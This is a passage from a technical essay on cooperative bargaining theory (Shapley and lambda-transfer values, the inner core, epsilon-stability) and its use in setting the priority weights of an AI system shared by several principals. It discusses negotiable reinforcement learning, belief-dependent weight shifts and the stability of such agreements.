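| Player 3 | 0 | 0 to either | 0.707 |

No player's contribution falls as the coalition grows, so the value must be in the inner core. The ball game also meets the cardinal convexity condition, which is stricter because it makes the lambda-transfer game convex for all weights. To show that the value is in the inner core, we only need to check the weights we intend to use.

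A value can fail the convexity test and still be in the inner core. In the variant with three strong pairs, equal weights always give a value of (0.816, 0.816, 0.816). The lambda-transfer game is convex only if r is at most 0.866, but the value stays in the inner core until r reaches 1.155. If the convexity test fails, the analyst should check directly whether each coalition's Shapley values add up to at least v(S), using the numbers she already has from computing the value. At a corner of the frontier, she should also try other weights, because the outcome may pass this check with weights different from those that made it a value.

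The test can also reject every value with positive weights. In the earlier game with three such values, players 1 and 2 can get 7 each as a pair, but none of these values gives either player more than about 6.17. The inner core contains (7, 7, 0) instead, with any positive weight on player 3 up to 1.

In large games, the value and the core are less likely to conflict. Hart reports a theorem by Wooders and Zame for TU games in which separate groups never lose by combining and no player's contribution exceeds a fixed limit. In these games, if each player has enough close substitutes, the Shapley value is almost in the core, meaning that no coalition could gain more than a small amount per member by leaving. Wooders and Zame also extended their results to NTU games, using the lambda-transfer value.

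### When no weights pass

If the inner core is empty, the analyst can ask how large a cost of leaving would make an outcome stable. With a cost of ε per member, measured in weighted utility, the test becomes

Σ λᵢxᵢ ≥ v(S) − ε|S|,

where the sum runs over the members of S and |S| is their number. The smallest ε for which some feasible outcome passes identifies the outcome that violates the original test least.

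In Roth's game with p = 1/2 and equal weights, that outcome is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Each pair could secure a total of 1 but gets 2/3, so ε is 1/6. In the variant with three strong pairs and r = 1.2, equal weights again give equal payoffs. Each pair could secure a total of 1.697 but gets 1.633, so ε is 0.032.

Choosing the weights that minimize ε can push someone's weight towards zero. In Roth's game with p = 1/2, the outcome (0.5, 0.5, 0) needs an ε of only 0.025 if player 3's weight is 0.1, and 0.0025 if it is 0.01. ε shrinks because player 3's possible gain is given so little weight. Setting a minimum weight would prevent this, but the minimum would then largely determine the answer. It's better to fix the weights first, for example by using those of the lambda-transfer value, and then calculate ε.

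Iehlé also mentions enlarging the whole group's feasible set until the core is no longer empty. The same idea works for the inner core. With three strong pairs and r = 1.2, increasing everything the whole group can secure by about 4% would let each player get 0.849, which is as much as a pair could give each of its members. A funder could use this to work out how large a subsidy would keep the group together, but the players can't reach that outcome without the subsidy.

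Leaving must also involve a real loss. With a notice period, a forfeited deposit or the trouble of finding new premises, each member of a pair might well lose more than 0.032. If they lose less than that, two of the players can still do better on their own, even under equal weights.

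## Setting an AI's priority weights with these rules

Organizations that share an AI system can often leave and run their own, so they too need weights that keep the group together. Research on AI with several principals has mostly left the choice of those weights open. *Projection Optimization* (2025), which proposes ways to train one language model for several groups, takes a positive weight for each group as given. Other work explains how the weights should change as the system observes the world, but not how to set them initially.

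### Weights that shift with the evidence

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who want to build an AI system together. They have different utility functions and beliefs, and each knows what the other believes. They must agree on a policy, which specifies what the system will do after every possible sequence of observations. A policy is Pareto optimal if it is efficient when each party calculates its expected utility with its own beliefs.

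The system can choose between policies at random before it starts, so the set of expected utilities is convex. As with the council's lotteries, every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximizes some weighted sum, w₁E₁[u₁] + w₂E₂[u₂], where E₁ and E₂ are expectations under each party's beliefs. An expectation adds up what happens after each possible observation, multiplied by its probability, and the system can plan for each observation separately. So after observing o, it should maximize

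w₁P₁(o)E₁[u₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[u₂ | o],

where P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that the two parties gave to o, given the system's actions. In effect, the system multiplies each party's weight by how well that party predicted what happened.

Critch illustrates this with a robot that has to share a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the robot will see a red cake and a 10% chance that it will see a green one, and Bob believes the opposite. If the robot starts with equal weights and sees red, the weights become 9 to 1 in Alice's favor and it gives her the whole cake, while if it sees green, it gives the whole cake to Bob. Both expect a utility of 27 from this policy, compared with 20 from an even split.

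No fixed weights can produce this result. If Alice has less than a third of the total weight, Bob gets the cake whatever its colour. If she has more than two-thirds, she gets it, and in between they share it. At the two borderline weights, the robot could use the colour to break ties, but either Alice or Bob would still expect no more than 20.

The agreement works as a bet, and its drawback is that the actual utilities add up to 30 whatever colour the robot sees, while sharing would have given 40. The policy is better only in the sense that both prefer it beforehand, and at least one of them is wrong about the cake. A designer who cares about outcomes could reasonably reject the policy.

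Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested a small system of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, using a grid that represented a frozen lake. Principal 1 wanted the system to reach one goal and believed every move would succeed. Principal 2 wanted it to reach another and believed each move had a 20% chance of failing. When the ice wasn't slippery, the system first headed for principal 2's goal, but after eight successful moves it turned towards principal 1's. Each success raised principal 1's relative weight by a quarter, so eight successes multiplied it by about six.

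When the ice was slippery, the system slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so his weight fell to zero and could never recover. One overconfident belief can remove all of a principal's influence, however large his initial weight. A designer could guard against this by rejecting probabilities of exactly zero.

### What existing work offers for the initial weights

Critch notes that Pareto optimality isn't enough, because a policy that serves one principal and ignores the other is Pareto optimal too. The weights also have to leave each principal at least as well off as its best alternative to an agreement would. With three or more principals, groups of them have such alternatives as well, and the lambda-transfer value and the inner core take these into account.

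Recent work on AI uses the core for related purposes. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes it as the stability condition for a federation of independently owned agents. In *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the players are AI agents rather than the people they serve. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) uses a version of the core to pay creators whose work contributes to AI-generated content. Utility is transferable in that problem because the payments are in money. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) looks for one policy that serves several people, but it adapts voting methods that need only each person's ranking of policies.

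*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) comes closest to setting an AI's priority weights with these rules. Its system writes a statement on behalf of several people. A language model represents each person, and the person's utility from a statement is the probability that this model would produce it. The system chooses a lottery over statements. A group containing a fraction f of the people can block the lottery if another lottery, with its utilities multiplied by f, would still leave no member worse off and at least one better off. Blair and Larson show that maximizing the product of everyone's expected utilities gives a lottery that no group can block. In a simulation with 81 possible statements, no group could block their lottery, but groups could block a uniformly random choice and the statement with the largest total utility.

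Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, use the same definition for organizations that train a shared model without pooling their raw data. To prove that a core-stable model exists, they look for one that maximizes the weighted sum of utilities when each organization's weight is 1 divided by its utility from that model. These weights also pass the inner core's test if a coalition of s out of n organizations can secure s/n of its members' utilities from any model. Each organization's weighted utility from the chosen model is 1, so the total is n, and no other model has a higher total. A coalition can therefore get a weighted total of at most s/n × n = s from any other model, and its members already get s from the chosen one.

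Both papers base a coalition's claim on its size rather than on what it could do if it left. In the ball game, this approach gives equal weights because it ignores the option principals 1 and 2 have as a pair.

None of this work uses the lambda-transfer value or the inner core to set an AI's weights over its principals. That use is an inference from the theory, and nobody appears to have tested it in practice.

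### From a list of principals to an outcome

The designer first needs a rule for who may register as a separate principal, because an organization may be able to increase its share by registering its departments separately. Suppose two organizations can earn 120 by sharing a system and nothing otherwise, and can divide the money freely. The Shapley value gives them 60 each. If one organization registers two departments as separate principals, and the agreement needs both departments' consent, each of the three principals gets 40, so that organization collects 80.

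Some players might not be principals. A hosting company that can switch the system off affects what every coalition can achieve, even if the system isn't meant to serve the company. Leaving the company out of the game assumes that the others could carry on without it. People the system affects get no weight if they aren't players.

The next step is to work out what each group could do if it left, which depends on its computing power, data, staff and legal rights. *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (2021) gives an example in which groups that leave can train on their own data. It proves that no group gains by leaving if no participant has more than a certain amount of data.

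Sharing isn't always stable, though. *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (2025) includes an example that could describe three firms pooling computing power. Each firm has one unit of computing power to use on two kinds of output, and whatever a coalition produces affects all its members. A unit of the first output is worth 2/3 to firms 1 and 2 but −2/3 to firm 3. A unit of the second is worth 1/3 to each firm.

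Firms 1 and 2 could leave and produce two units of the first output, worth 4/3 to each of them. To match this, all three firms would have to produce at least one unit of the first output, leaving at most two units of the second. Firm 3 would then get at most 0, but it can get 1/3 alone. The core is therefore empty, and so is the inner core. The example assumes that firm 3 escapes the unwanted output by leaving. If rival systems would still affect each other, the analyst has to choose one of the definitions of V(S) that account for outsiders.

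Legal rights can affect the weights as much as hardware does. In the ball game, a contract that stopped principals 1 and 2 from running a system without principal 3 would double his weight.

The choice of rule depends partly on whether principals can compensate each other. If they can't, Harsanyi's value has an advantage because it doesn't credit a pair with gains that its members couldn't share. The designer also has to decide whether options that nobody will use should affect the result. Curello and Jindani (2025), in *Bargaining with transfers*, consider two towns that share the cost of a park. Location A is worth 10 to town 1 and 5 to town 2, location B is worth 5 and 8, and a park at either location costs 10. The towns choose A because its total value is larger. In one version of their rule, town 1 ends up with 3.5 and town 2 with 1.5 after costs. Without location B, the same formula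 would give them 5 and 0, so town 2 benefits from an option that the towns reject.

Once a rule has produced weights and payoffs, the designer can apply the inner core's test to them. If they fail, she can check whether the objecting coalition could really leave, since the test also allows imaginary transfers of utility.

Finally, the designer has to decide whether to give the system the weights or the outcome. Critch points out that weights identify only a facet of the frontier, so if the facet is flat, the system might pick a point on it that leaves someone below their fallback. He suggests changing the utilities slightly so that the frontier curves, but the way it curves then determines the outcome. In Roth's game with equal weights, subtracting a tiny multiple of the squared expected payoffs would make the system give each player a third, even if the designer had computed Harsanyi's value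 and wanted (0.433, 0.433, 0.133). She can avoid this by also giving the system the intended payoffs to break ties, but it will have only the weights for decisions that nobody foresaw.

### A bet in the ball game

Suppose three principals in the ball game give their system the weights (1, 1, 0.5), so they expect payoffs of (0.943, 0.943, 0.471). The system then observes an event that principal 3 had given a probability of 0.9 and the other two had given 0.3. Multiplying the weights by these probabilities gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.45), or (1, 1, 1.5) after rescaling.

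If the feasible sets haven't changed, the best outcome is now (0.686, 0.686, 1.029). Principals 1 and 2 can get 0.707 each by themselves, so they would block it. In the inner core, principal 3's weight can be at most 1.41. Principals 1 and 2 would therefore have had a reason to leave after any event that principal 3 considered more than 2.83 times as likely as they did.

If the event doesn't happen, the weights become (1, 1, 0.071) and principal 3 gets only 0.071. He has to accept his loss because he can't do better alone, whereas the other two can leave rather than accept theirs.

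Part of the problem is that the initial weights came from a game without bets. By their own beliefs, principals 1 and 2 each expect only 0.905 from the shifting weights, compared with 0.943 from fixed weights, so they would have had good reason to reject this plan at the start.

To correct this, we can compute the lambda-transfer value for plans that depend on the event. With weights of (1, 1, t), the total for all three principals is

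v(N) = √2 · [√(0.18 + 0.81t²) + √(0.98 + 0.01t²)].

The first square root covers the case in which the event happens, and the second covers the case in which it doesn't. Each is the length of the vector of weights after multiplying each weight by its principal's probability for that case. Principals 1 and 2 agree, so their total as a pair is still 1.414. The Shapley value is now feasible when t is about 0.327.

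| Plan | Payoffs if the event happens | Payoffs if it doesn't | Payoffs each principal expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, t = 0.5 | (0.943, 0.943, 0.471) | (0.943, 0.943, 0.471) | (0.943, 0.943, 0.471) |
| Shifting weights, starting at t = 0.5 | (0.686, 0.686, 1.029) | (0.999, 0.999, 0.071) | (0.905, 0.905, 0.933) |
| Shifting weights, starting at t = 0.327 | (0.822, 0.822, 0.806) | (0.999, 0.999, 0.047) | (0.946, 0.946, 0.730) |

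Under the last plan, everyone expects more than with fixed weights, and principals 1 and 2 have no reason to leave if the event happens. Principal 3 starts with a lower weight because the others need compensation for taking a bet on terms that favour him.

Recomputing the weights doesn't always help. If principals 1 and 2 had given the event a probability of only 0.05, the initial weight on principal 3 would be 0.217. The event would multiply that weight by 18, to 3.9, while the other two would have 0.341 each. They would then have a much stronger reason to leave than in the original example.

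### Keeping the agreement

The theory of shifting weights assumes that the principals can't change the policy once the system is running. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) acknowledge that such contracts work only if the principals still uphold them after the bets are settled. They add that principals usually keep some control over a real system, which their model leaves out.

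The frozen-lake experiment shows when a principal might want to end the agreement. At each step, Desai and colleagues ran 100 simulations to estimate what the losing principal would expect from then on. When the ice wasn't slippery, principal 2's expectations fell sharply once the system turned towards the other goal. When it was slippery, principal 1 could see after the first slip that the system would never reach his goal.

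An enforceable contract or a large enough penalty for leaving would solve the problem. In the ball game with initial weights of (1, 1, 0.5), principals 1 and 2 would each gain only 0.021 by leaving after the event, so even a small deposit could keep them from leaving. In the version where they had given the event a probability of 0.05, they would each gain 0.366.

The designer could instead limit how far the weights can move. If the system stops raising principal 3's weight at 1.41, the others get 0.707 each and have no reason to leave. Starting from a weight of 0.5, this limit reduces principal 3's expected payoff from 0.933 to 0.907, but that payoff no longer depends on the others keeping their word.

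Renegotiation is harder to deal with. Once the event has happened and everyone knows it, the principals have nothing left to bet on. If they recompute the lambda-transfer value from their current options, they get (1, 1, 0.5) again, which cancels principal 3's winnings. If they all expect this, the bet never takes place, and principal 3 expects 0.471 instead of the 0.730 he could have expected under the recomputed plan.

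The agreement should therefore specify in advance which events would reopen the weights. A change in what a group can do alone, such as when it acquires a data centre, might be a good reason to reopen them, but an observation that only settles a bet shouldn't be. One event can both change what a group can do alone and settle a bet, and the principals may disagree about which part of the change in weights should stand.

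### Paying with weight

Principals might prevent some breakdowns by transferring weight to each other. After the event in the ball game, principal 3 could lower his weight from 1.5 to 1.41. He would get 1 instead of 1.029, but he would get nothing if the others left.

Critch suggests that principals could similarly trade weight for information. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she might accept a lower weight to learn what he knows, because the system would then serve her interests better. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a post about bargaining, likewise describes weights as a kind of side payment that principals could use instead of money.

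Weight is a less convenient currency than money because the same increase in weight can be worth different amounts. In the cake example, raising Alice's share of the total weight from 0.35 to 0.65 changes nothing, since the robot still splits the cake, but raising it just above two-thirds gets her the whole cake. In the ball game, raising principal 3's weight from 0.5 to 0.75 increases his payoff by 0.19, while raising it from 1 to 1.25 increases it by only 0.12.

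Transfers of weight could still make Shapley's imaginary transfers more realistic. In Roth's game, player 3 can't share his 0.8 with a partner. If the same system also made other decisions for them, he could give his partner more weight in those decisions. The analyst should then include the other decisions in the game and calculate what the pair could achieve. She also has to assume that the pair would have its own system after leaving, and that this system would apply the weights they agreed on.

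Transfers also don't settle what a fair division is. In the post's example, Alice and Bob share 100 tokens, each worth a cent to her and $10 million to him. The post's answer is that Bob should take all the tokens and give Alice half of the money. One commenter objected that an equal split ignores the difference in their exchange rates. Both sides could agree that Bob should cash in the tokens and still disagree about how to divide the billion dollars.

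### The case for these rules, and the objections

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that alignment researchers often cite Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem to justify combining people's preferences. The theorem supports using a weighted sum but doesn't determine the weights. The lambda-transfer value supplies them without an outside comparison of utilities, and principals can examine its axioms before they agree. The inner core adds a check that no group has a reason to leave. These are advantages when the principals are independent organizations with no authority above them.

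The most serious objection is that power determines the weights. In the ball game, principal 3 loses half of his weight because the other two could run a system without him, which has no bearing on how much his interests matter. One reply, based on Critch's argument for cooperation, is that the parties will build separate systems if a shared one isn't attractive enough, and then the question of whose values the shared system should serve won't arise.

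That argument justifies giving people enough to make them stay, but no more. With equal weights in the ball game, each principal gets 0.816, which is more than the 0.707 that principals 1 and 2 could get by leaving. Their option to leave justifies keeping principal 3's weight at or below 1.41, but not reducing it to 0.5. A designer who thinks the three matter equally can therefore use equal weights here and keep the inner core as a constraint.

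Nakamura (2025) draws a similar distinction in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*. Some axioms make sense when a solution ought to reflect bargaining power. If there is already a welfare function for judging outcomes, the case for those axioms is weaker, and so is the case for ignoring the units of utility.

Using the inner core as a constraint doesn't protect someone the others can do without. If the rest of the group could achieve the same weighted total without her, they could block any outcome that gave her a positive payoff. The inner core therefore gives her nothing, and so does the lambda-transfer value if she adds nothing to smaller coalitions either. A patient whose hospital and insurer share an AI system might be in this position. If the others care about her, their utility functions should already reflect it. Otherwise, the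 designer has to guarantee her a minimum before applying the rule, or give coalitions claims based on their size, as Blair and Larson do.

Another possible reply is to start with unequal weights. Chaudhury and colleagues extend their definition to participants of unequal importance. One way to apply this idea to the ball game is to maximize x₁x₂x₃², which counts principal 3 as two people. The result is (0.707, 0.707, 1), with utility weights of (1, 1, 1.41). If the group gave him any more importance, the others would have a reason to leave. The importance numbers have to come from outside the game, but they don't depend on the units of utility. They might reflect how many people each principal represents.

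These calculations rely on what the principals report. A principal gains nothing by multiplying its utilities by ten, because the weights adjust, but it does gain by exaggerating its fallback, as Critch warns. If principals 1 and 2 claim they can secure payoffs in a disk of radius 1.2 instead of 1, the lambda-transfer value gives them 0.970 each and cuts principal 3's payoff from 0.471 to 0.343. The exaggeration also lowers the inner core's limit on principal 3's weight from 1.41 to 0.88, so equal weights would appear unstable. An auditor can check a group's computing power and contracts, but it is harder to verify how well the group's own system would work before anyone has built it.

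The rules also need a worth for every coalition, and 20 principals can form 1,048,575 coalitions. If the principals belong to two groups of ten identical members, only 120 different cases remain. Rules based on a coalition's size don't need these worths, because they derive every coalition's claim from what the whole group can do. Otherwise, the analyst can estimate the Shapley value from a random sample of joining orders, and 1,000 orders of 20 principals involve at most 20,000 coalitions. She can't establish stability from a sample, because a coalition missing from it might be one that would leave.
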